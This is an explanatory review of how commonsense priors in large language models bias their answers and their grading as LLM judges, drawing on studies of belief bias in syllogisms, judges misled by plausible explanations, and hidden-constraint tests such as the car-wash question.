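# Commonsense biases in large language models and their effect on evaluation in specialised fields

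## What commonsense priors are and how language models are used as evaluators

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns expectations about what is usual or plausible, such as that birds fly, that a cough is more often a cold than a tumour, and that shops close at night. A *commonsense prior* is an expectation of this kind that the model applies before it takes account of the details of a case. The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means the probability someone gives a claim before looking at new evidence.

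These expectations are usually right, and a model needs them to be useful. They cause errors when a case is an exception and the model treats it as ordinary. Medicine, law, finance, economics and mathematics have many exceptions, and knowing them is a large part of an expert's job. Language models now grade answers in these fields as well as giving them, so a misplaced expectation can lead to a wrong grade. A model's grade can also differ from a human's because the model lacks specialist knowledge or because experts disagree about what deserves a pass. The two grades alone are not enough to tell why they differ.

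### Where the expectations come from

The *training distribution* is the material that developers trained a model on and how often each kind of thing appears in it. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model has stored from that material in its parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts, as opposed to what a user supplies in the prompt. It includes commonsense priors as well as specific facts, such as a drug's usual dose or the date of a treaty.

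Training pushes a model to give high probability to the word that actually came next. If the preceding text pins that word down, well and good. If it doesn't, the best available guess is whatever is most frequent. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, showed this in its simplest form, with the frequencies of single words. They found that a model's probability for the next word splits roughly into two factors:

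P(word given context) ∝ (frequency of the word in training text)^λ × (support for the word from the context)

The exponent λ measures how much raw word frequency counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Across 200 encyclopedia passages, λ started high and fell as each passage went on. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, so the fall was due to the information in the passage and not to length alone. Word frequency is very different from common sense, but this is a clear example of a model relying on what was common in training when its context provides little information.

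Language models also favour probable text in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with a single mechanically determined answer, such as decoding a simple cipher. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at decoding was 51% when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the gap is interesting because the decoding rule is no harder when the message is unlikely.

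Readers need priors because questions leave out nearly everything the asker takes for granted. A good reasoner keeps a default conclusion when given irrelevant details and revises it when given relevant ones. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies, keep that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a sparrow, and drop it on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the top models of the time did well on cases like the sparrow, while smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku scored about 75%.

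Setting a commonsense prior aside is harder, partly because models can confuse unusual events with impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities models gave to sentences about impossible events and to sentences about merely atypical ones, and found that these probabilities did not reliably separate the two. A grader that relied on plausibility alone could presumably make the same mistake and mark down an answer that is rare but true.

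### Missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge

Language models sometimes give silly answers to everyday questions because they lack common sense. In other cases, a model can state the relevant fact when asked but still gives the answer that suits the ordinary situation. More training text, or a reference book in the prompt, should help with a missing fact, but it is much less clear that either helps when the model fails to apply a fact it already has. This misapplied common sense is the more worrying fault in a grader because a quiz on the facts won't reveal it.

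Asking a model for the missing fact separately helps show whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on questions with an unstated requirement, such as having to bring the car to the car wash, and then probed some of the failures. The models could often supply the missing common sense once the original framing was removed. *BrainBench* (2026) similarly describes models' failures on its brainteasers as "not a lack of knowledge" but a failure to use it in context, though this is an interpretation of the errors and was not tested in a separate experiment.

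Another approach is to sample several answers to the same question. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) tested three models that read images this way, using pictures that contradict the usual expectation. Going from one sampled answer to eight raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points. The paper concludes that the models could access the visual evidence but the prior suppressed it. Some of the rise must be luck, since even a model that is guessing is more likely to be right at least once in eight answers than in one.

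The most careful measurement also uses images. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) first asked each model the questions without the pictures to find its default answers. They then added pictures showing something rare but real, and counted how often the model kept its first answer when the picture contradicted it. GPT-5.5 did so in 26% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. In one example, which is close to a marking task, a picture shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most of the mainstream models answered 114, the correct total.

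In that study, models stuck to their priors most on scientific and mathematical items. Six representative models agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time, so a researcher can't safely assume that a model has the prior they expect. Ma and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no better, which is stronger than their averages support. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate falls from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 30% at 38 billion. None of these percentages is an estimate for a model that grades text.

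### A prior against a finding

Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, one of which is 20 times as common as the other among such patients. A test then produces a finding that is 30 times as likely under the rare condition as under the common one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the initial odds of the rare condition, 1 to 20, by 30, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The rare condition should be the leading diagnosis, but only narrowly, with a probability of 60%.

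Suppose the reasoner gives the finding only half its weight on the logarithmic scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding. The finding then shifts the odds by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, instead of 30. The odds in favour of the common condition fall from 20 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1, so the reasoner still names the wrong condition despite taking the finding into account. With these numbers, the same happens at any weight below about 88%.

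This example is an illustration, not a measured mechanism, and the measured results are mixed. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer, attributed to a source such as a tool or a user, and estimated how much weight each model's initial leanings kept in its final answer. A rational reasoner would keep a weight of 1, but the nine models kept between 0.20 and 0.65, so their priors counted for too little. In the medical example, if the prior had a weight of 0.4 and the finding kept its full strength, the rare condition would be favoured by about 9 to 1, far more than it should be. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' deference to users, lists both errors among the known departures from Bayes' rule. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is, and conservatism means changing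 a belief too little in response to new evidence.

A model also does not seem to give old beliefs a fixed weight relative to new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open-weight models the results of 64 coin tosses, added new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the old evidence counted for. The correct answer is 64. Across the models, the figure ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt had listed the tosses one by one, and from 9 to 151 when it had given only the totals. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the figure was between 58 and 67. We can therefore learn little about how a model treats evidence in general from a single wrong answer on an atypical case, because the wording of the evidence may have made the difference.

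### How far models share human common sense

Calling these expectations "common sense" assumes that they resemble people's. Five years ago it was unclear whether language models had much common sense at all. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They extrapolated that human-level scores on three of them would take at least 100 trillion parameters. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, because by 2024 a version of GPT-4 scored 97% on OpenBookQA, a similar test on which people score 91.7%.

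Those two figures come from *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025). The researchers argue that such tests measure the wrong thing, because somebody has to write the answer key and people disagree about what is obvious. They therefore used no answer key. They collected 4,407 short statements from news reports, campaign emails, aphorisms, AI databases and online participants, and used ratings from 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Thirty-five models answered the same questions about every statement. A respondent's score is the geometric mean of how often its own answer matches the human majority's and how often it predicts that majority correctly.

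The median person scored 79.4%, and 25 of the 35 models scored lower. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the people. GPT-5, released in August 2025 and the newest model in the study, scored 75.7%, though the researchers had told it to leave out any explanation or reasoning, which may have lowered its score.

A below-median score is weaker evidence of a defect than it seems, because the statements include partisan claims and sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", with which 12 of 21 raters agreed. A model that disagrees with this saying loses credit, even though nine raters gave the same answer. Almost all the models did markedly better on statements of fact and on statements about the physical world, the kind of common sense that a grader in medicine or engineering would mostly use.

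When the researchers split the human raters into random halves and compared how commonsensical each half found the same statements, the correlation was only 0.60. The highest correlation between any model and the human ratings was 0.43, which is a real shortfall but should be measured from 0.60 rather than 1. The Computational Social Science Lab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from the same research group, adds that people's accuracy in guessing what others believe depends heavily on the topic. They overestimate belief in religious statements but are, on average, almost perfectly calibrated on technical ones. There is no single body of common sense for a model to match. What is typical for a model is whatever was typical in its training data, and that may differ from the public's view as well as from a specialist's.

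### Language models as judges

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually those of other models. LLM judges are appealing because they can read thousands of free-form answers and give a verdict with reasons on each. Expert grading is expensive, hard to scale and inconsistent, as Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Older automatic scores mostly count the words that an answer shares with a reference text.

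Researchers mostly use judges in one of three set-ups, sometimes in combination:

- **Comparing two answers.** The judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie. Nothing in the prompt need say what the right answer is, so the judge's own sense of what is plausible has the most room here.
- **Grading against a reference answer.** The prompt includes a *reference answer*, the answer key that the judge is to grade against. The judge's task is to decide whether the candidate answer matches it, and trouble can arise when the key disagrees with the judge's parametric knowledge.
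- **Grading by rubric.** A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, for example that it names the right drug and warns about kidney disease. The judge checks the answer against each item, and somebody has to have thought of the items that matter.

The evaluation set-up can change a model's verdict. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 when it scores them separately, then prefer the second when it compares them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

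Taking a medical examination and marking one are different tasks for a model, and treating results about one as results about the other causes a good deal of confusion. A model acting as a judge may not need to solve the problem if the prompt includes an answer key. Kawada and Kellis measured producing an answer, checking a proposed answer and using a proposed answer as separate abilities, and found that models could verify some answers they could not generate. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it adopted that same answer in 93 to 100% of cases when asked to solve the problem. Kawada and Kellis did not study grading itself, but their results are a good reason to treat a model's errors as a test-taker as indirect evidence about its errors as a judge.

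### Measuring agreement

The direct evidence comes from giving the same answers to a judge and to a human expert and comparing the marks. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which both gave the same mark. It can flatter a judge badly. Take 100 answers, of which the expert passes 80 and the judge also passes 80, and suppose that they agree on 74:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
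|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert passes** | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| **Expert fails** | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable. But two graders who each passed 80% of answers at random, without reading them, would both pass 64 on average (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4 (0.2 × 0.2), and so agree on 68. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts that chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over it:

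kappa = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so this judge did little better than chance. It passed 13 of the 20 answers that the expert failed, as the bottom row of marks shows.

Kappa depends on the pass rate. Had both graders passed 50 answers out of 100 and again agreed on 74, they would have been expected to agree on 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.48. Kappas from two studies with very different pass rates therefore aren't directly comparable, and it helps to have the raw table as well.

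Whether an LLM judge's kappa is good enough depends on *expert-expert agreement*, which is how often two qualified people give the same grade. This is the right standard because a single expert's marks contain mistakes and judgement calls that a colleague would have made differently. If two cardiologists grade the same set of answers and reach a kappa of 0.5 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them disagrees with them no more than they disagree with one another, so it makes little sense to fault it for falling short of 1. If the cardiologists reach 0.9, the same judge is worse than a second cardiologist would be. The comparison is fair only if the experts graded the same answers under the same instructions as the judge.

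Even then, agreement with experts can understate or overstate a judge's accuracy. Experts who trained in the same place may share a mistake, and a judge that avoids it will look worse. A judge can also match the experts' overall rate of agreement with one another while making its errors on atypical cases where the experts would easily agree.

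## Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A statement is *plausible* if it fits what we know about the world. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give examples in which the two come apart:

- **Believable but invalid.** All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
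- **Unbelievable but valid.** All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

Roses are flowers, but the premises don't establish it, since mice also need water and aren't flowers. The second conclusion does follow from its premises, and is false only because the first premise is false.

Both examples are syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. *Belief bias* is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. Language model researchers often call it a *content effect*, because the subject matter affects a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form. A grader with this bias would pass bad reasoning if the conclusion was familiar and fail good reasoning if it was surprising.

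### Belief bias in people

The classic experiments are those of Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They used the same premises to support different conclusions. From "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive", it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which nearly everyone believes. In the first experiment, 24 students read short passages containing such premises and said whether a conclusion followed. They accepted these shares of the conclusions:

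| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 92% | 46% |
| **Invalid** | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, students accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones. Validity made some difference in two later experiments, but the bias remained large. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed, but they still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

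Logic affects people's judgments of an argument more when the conclusion is unbelievable. One explanation is that people check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, which Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Another is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and accept anything the premises don't rule out. A grader who used selective scrutiny would miss faulty reasoning behind answers that looked right.

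### The same pattern in language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for this pattern in language models. A later version, which became an article in the journal PNAS Nexus, added human participants. It covers five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2, on three tasks:

- **Simple inference.** Given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", the model chooses between "seas are smaller than puddles" and "seas are bigger than puddles". People and models both did well, and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy.
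- **Syllogisms.** People and all five models were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion pointed to the right answer. Their main error was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.
- **The Wason selection task.** Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule means turning over D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. They find it easier when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age. The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, clearly so in three cases and marginally in the other two.

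Despite their bias, the models generally did better on the Wason task than the human participants, who scored around chance overall. The bias was smallest on the easiest task, so a model that passes a simple test of logic may still be biased on a harder one. Lampinen and colleagues scored the models by the probability of each possible answer immediately after the question, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

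They suggest two possible origins for the bias. Models may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text, or they may learn that believable statements are more common in that text, which helps them predict it. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two.

A year later, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported that this bias seemed to grow after instruction tuning, the further training on examples of instructions and good responses that turns a model into an assistant. The paper measures the bias as how much more accurate a model is when belief points to the right answer than on arguments about made-up things. On invalid arguments, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.31 for Mistral 7B and from 0.03 to 0.39 for T5, a Google model. GPT-4 scored 0.41 in a slightly different set-up.

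Tuning did not necessarily teach the models to be prejudiced. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy rose along with the bias. A model that gives much the same answer to every argument is barely responding to the content, so it will score near zero on bias. Lampinen and colleagues also found no consistent difference between tuned and untuned models.

By late 2025, the best models had almost no belief bias on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. Accuracy was lower under conflict by 1.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 46.9 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

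The large gaps, however, are poor evidence of belief bias. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the "conflict" cases were valid arguments, which a model should accept. By their numbers, a model that rejected every argument would have a gap of about 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so its 46.9-point gap may mostly reflect a tendency to reject arguments. The small gaps are more convincing, because both Gemini models were right at least 98% of the time in both groups.

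### Where validity and plausibility meet inside a model

These results show that models confuse validity with plausibility, but they do not show how. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) examined the internal workings of ten open-weight models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones.

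The researchers first measured the bias in Qwen2.5-32B when it had to answer at once. It correctly judged 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions. Among invalid arguments, it correctly judged 98% of those with false conclusions and 67.5% of those with true ones. They define the content effect as the average of these two gaps, which is 0.348 here. A score of 0 means that plausibility has no influence, and 1 means that it fully determines the answer.

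The next step was to locate each property. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the state just before the model answered and computed, for each layer:

validity direction = (average state when the model answers "valid") − (average state when it answers "invalid")

They found a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true or false. To test whether these directions affected the model's answers, they added them to or subtracted them from its internal state and counted how often the answer flipped. Changes in late layers flipped the answer nearly every time, while changes in early layers almost never did.

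They then compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the two models they report most fully, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. As a control, they compared validity with whether a request is harmless and with whether one category is broader than another. Those similarities were all between −0.17 and 0.13.

The overlap also correlated with the models' behaviour. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.06 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity. Correlation alone wouldn't show that plausibility influences judgements of validity, so the researchers tested for a causal effect. They added or subtracted the *plausibility* direction while the model was judging *validity*, which flipped many of the verdicts. Using the validity direction to change plausibility judgements also worked.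 In nine of the ten models, the intervention changed more than three quarters of the answers in at least one layer, while in Qwen3-4B it changed about half.

This is good evidence that the two judgements share some internal processing, but it is less certain what they share. "Valid" and "true" are close in meaning, and the researchers took the directions from just before the model produced one of these words, so some of the overlap may come from the model preparing an approving answer. The controls make this less likely but don't rule it out, because neither has answer words that close in meaning to "valid" and "invalid".

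Another change to the model's internal state reduced the bias, as did asking for step-by-step reasoning. For the first method, the researchers subtracted the average state during plausibility questions from the average during validity questions, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's state while it judged arguments. At the best layer, this lowered the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the same model's content effect to about 0.10.

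Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change the overlap between the two directions. The model seems to reach better answers without separating the two properties, perhaps because it has already written down the logical steps when it answers. If so, a model used as a judge could still show the bias when it has to give a quick verdict, even if it does well when it reasons at length.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, did somewhat better, but that training may not be the reason. When they had to answer at once, the Qwen-3 reasoning models had content effects between 0.06 and 0.22, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for the older Qwen-2.5 models. Gemma-3 models, which are not reasoning models, also had lower effects, from 0.13 to 0.21. Writing out the steps brought three of the four Qwen-3 models below 0.02 but left Qwen3-32B at 0.06.

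Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the confusion comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises. That text would then contain few arguments like the one about whales.

### A plausible explanation for a wrong answer

A judge often faces the risk that a believable argument will make a wrong conclusion look right. This is the reverse of a syllogism test, where a believable conclusion can make a bad argument look valid. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested this risk in October 2026 with 14 judges that read both images and text.

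They gave each judge an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, but no reference answer. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to elicit false descriptions. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all from GPT-5.4 mini. Cai and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the explanation that came with them. On average, the judges rejected these shares:

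| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation of another item | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Ordinary explanations misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion using 41 techniques, including flattery and threats. Generic filler slightly increased rejections, so the effect was not caused merely by adding text. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36 to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% for filler.

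Had the judges become more lenient, or had they become worse at telling right from wrong? Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Imagine that a judge gives every answer an inner score for correctness and accepts those above a cut-off. A more lenient judge lowers the cut-off and so accepts more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A judge that can no longer tell right from wrong gives both kinds similar scores, and no cut-off will separate them. The two quantities are:

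discrimination: d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

cut-off: c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower shares become negative. With no explanation, the average rates give a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.46. With a plain justification, they give a d′ of 0.61 and a c of −0.84. The cut-off (c) is therefore much lower with a plain justification, but discrimination (d′) is almost the same.

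Cai and colleagues calculated the changes judge by judge and reached the same conclusion. On average, the cut-off fell by 0.39 to 0.45 with the three kinds of plausible explanation. Discrimination rose by 0.04 to 0.09, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Psychologists have had a similar debate about people. The title of a 2010 paper that Poddar and colleagues cite describes belief bias as "a response bias effect", meaning a shift in willingness to say yes.

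A stricter cut-off can correct a lenient judge, but not one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The leniency is also hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because accepting more right answers made up for most of the extra mistakes.

These judges were not good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge with a d′ of 0.54 would score a right answer above a wrong one only about 65% of the time. This is probably in part because the models lacked knowledge, since on average they answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves.

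This is only part of the explanation, though. The researchers also tested 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about 6 percentage points.

Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the pattern on the main set by rejecting slightly more wrong answers when they came with a plausible explanation, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images. The judges from Google and OpenAI ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so these numbers may overstate the problem for judges allowed more reasoning. But when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised the ratings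 of wrong answers.

A good explanation is normally some evidence that an answer is right, and the judges could not have known that the researchers had supplied equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. But the judges could check the images, which the explanations should not have outweighed so often.

### How far this applies to professional grading

Syllogisms are an odd way to test a professional's reasoning. *Uncertain deduction* (2015), which Evans wrote with colleagues three decades after the original experiments, argues that the traditional method "maps quite poorly" onto real-world reasoning. People are told to assume the premises and treat every statement as simply true or false, which usually takes special training to do well.

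A grader in medicine or law should usually consider whether a conclusion is plausible. If a student argues that whales walk because all mammals do, a zoology examiner should fail the answer even though the argument is valid. A judge that ignored plausibility entirely would be worse at grading, so a high content effect on syllogisms doesn't show that a model will give wrong marks.

The results apply best to specialised fields when the mark depends on the reasoning. A medical student might write that everyone with measles has a fever, that this child has a fever, and that the child therefore has measles. The diagnosis may well be right, but the argument has the same flaw as the one about roses. An examiner marking only the diagnosis can pass the answer, but one marking the reasoning should not. A judge with belief bias would tend to award the mark for reasoning along with the mark for the diagnosis.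 Flawed proofs that read well pose the same problem in mathematics.

The opposite error, marking a correct answer wrong because it is surprising, may matter more in fields with many exceptions. The syllogism experiments give reason to expect this error, since people and models often rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. But Cai and colleagues did not compare surprising right answers with expected ones, so their experiment on explanations doesn't show whether judges make it.

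Much of what a grader does never comes up in judging a syllogism, which contains everything needed to solve it and has one correct verdict. For example, a clinical answer can be partly right, and an answer key can contradict the grader's own beliefs.

Errors on syllogisms are harder to interpret when the content is medical. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on syllogistic reasoning, cites earlier work in which models scored between 23% and 70% on biomedical syllogisms without worked examples. We can't tell from those scores alone whether the errors came from belief bias, difficulty with the terminology or faulty logic.

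One remedy for belief bias is to use a separate program to judge validity. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), another entry in the competition, describes a system that translates each argument into formal logic and then checks it with Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. Whether the conclusion is believable has no effect on the prover's verdict, though a mistake in translation can still make that verdict wrong. The method suits arguments that can be written out completely in formal logic. Few diagnoses or legal opinions can be, because they rest on unstated conditions and on judgements about how much each piece of evidence should count.

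## Everyday rules of thumb that override unstated conditions

A language model can miss an unstated condition even when a question needs no formal logic or specialist knowledge. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. That is good advice for most trips of 50 metres, but he needed to take the car with him.

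In the car wash question, the rule of thumb that short distances are for walking conflicts with another piece of common sense, that the car must be at the car wash. The question includes the distance, but the reader has to infer the requirement.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the same question to 53 models through Opper, a company that provides access to them. On the first try, 42 models said to walk. Over ten further tries, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time, and 33 were never right.

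People find the question harder than one might expect. When 10,000 people had to choose between "drive" and "walk", 71.5% chose "drive". *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) found that people and models make similar mistakes on other everyday questions. For example, if soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup still gets colder, but people and models often miss this. The 142 participants answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. These errors therefore don't show that models have less common sense than the average person, though a professional grader has to do better than the average person.

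Correct answers can also mislead. On the first try, Perplexity's Sonar model correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them would pollute more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten tries, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

### How distance competes with the hidden condition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to find out which models respond to the hidden condition, or *constraint*, and which reach the right answer some other way. They first measured how strongly seven open-weight models leaned towards each answer:

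s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for two trips, one to wash the car and one to buy coffee. Walking makes sense for the coffee trip if the shop is near.

If the constraint controlled the decision, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance and would not depend on distance at all. If the constraint were just one influence among others, the car-wash score would fall with distance as the coffee score does, but from a lower starting point:

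car-wash score at distance d ≈ coffee score at distance d + δ

Here δ is a negative number that measures the pull of the constraint. All seven models fitted the second description. Three of them show the range:

| | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| **Qwen3-32B** | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
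| **GPT-OSS-120B** | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's score of +4.9 means that it gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". The constraint had some effect, since the model favoured walking even more strongly when the trip was for coffee, but not enough to change the answer over short distances.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to choose driving at the usual distance. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small effect from the constraint was enough to change its answer. Someone who asked only the car-wash question would have concluded that the model had taken the car into account. In Wunderlich's test, which also required models to give their reasoning, it answered "drive" in only one of ten tries.

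Li and colleagues emphasise that the two curves correlate closely, at 0.80 or above in every case. This adds little, because any two curves that fall steadily will correlate well. The fall in the car-wash curve is more informative, because the car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance. The models had to answer at once, so the curves might look different for a model that reasons first.

A model can still answer correctly when the constraint is only one influence on its answer, if that influence is strong enough. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price.

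To see how widespread the problem was, the team wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. In most of them, a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with a hidden constraint. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic prompts with a constraint. They averaged only 61.5% when something had to be present at the destination, as with the car wash, and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds of constraint, such as a closed shop or a tool that can't do the job. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest.

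### Changing one fact

A researcher can test whether a model is responding to the constraint by removing the constraint and checking whether the answer changes. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. The model's answer will switch to "walk" if it depends on where the car needs to be, but not if "drive" was a cautious default. Two versions of a question that differ in one fact that changes the right answer are called a *minimal pair*.

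Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the better choice, because a person can carry a lamp. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version. In July 2026 they gave both versions of each pair to ten models, seven times each, as a choice between two labelled options.

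The *constraint-heavy* action is the one that satisfies the constraint, such as driving to the car wash. Let pA be the rate at which a model chooses it when the constraint is present, and pR the rate when the constraint is absent. The model's *selectivity* is the difference:

S = pA − pR

The score is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the constraint and 0 for a model that ignores it, even if the latter gets every constraint-present question right by always choosing the cautious option.

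The usual test counts only those constraint-present questions, so its score is pA. A fairer score is the average accuracy on the two versions, ½[pA + (1 − pR)]. Subtracting the fairer score from the usual one gives:

pA − ½[pA + (1 − pR)] = ½[pR − (1 − pA)]

On the right, pR is the rate at which a model acts on a constraint that isn't there (*over-application*), and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses a real one (*omission*). The usual test therefore overstates a model's ability by half the amount by which the over-application rate exceeds the omission rate.

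GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, which makes its selectivity 0.61. It missed 8% of the constraints that were present and applied 31% of those that were absent. Its average accuracy was 80.5%, so the usual test would have overstated it by 11.1 points, which is half of 30.6 minus 8.4, the same two rates before rounding. Some of the other results were:

| | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
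| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
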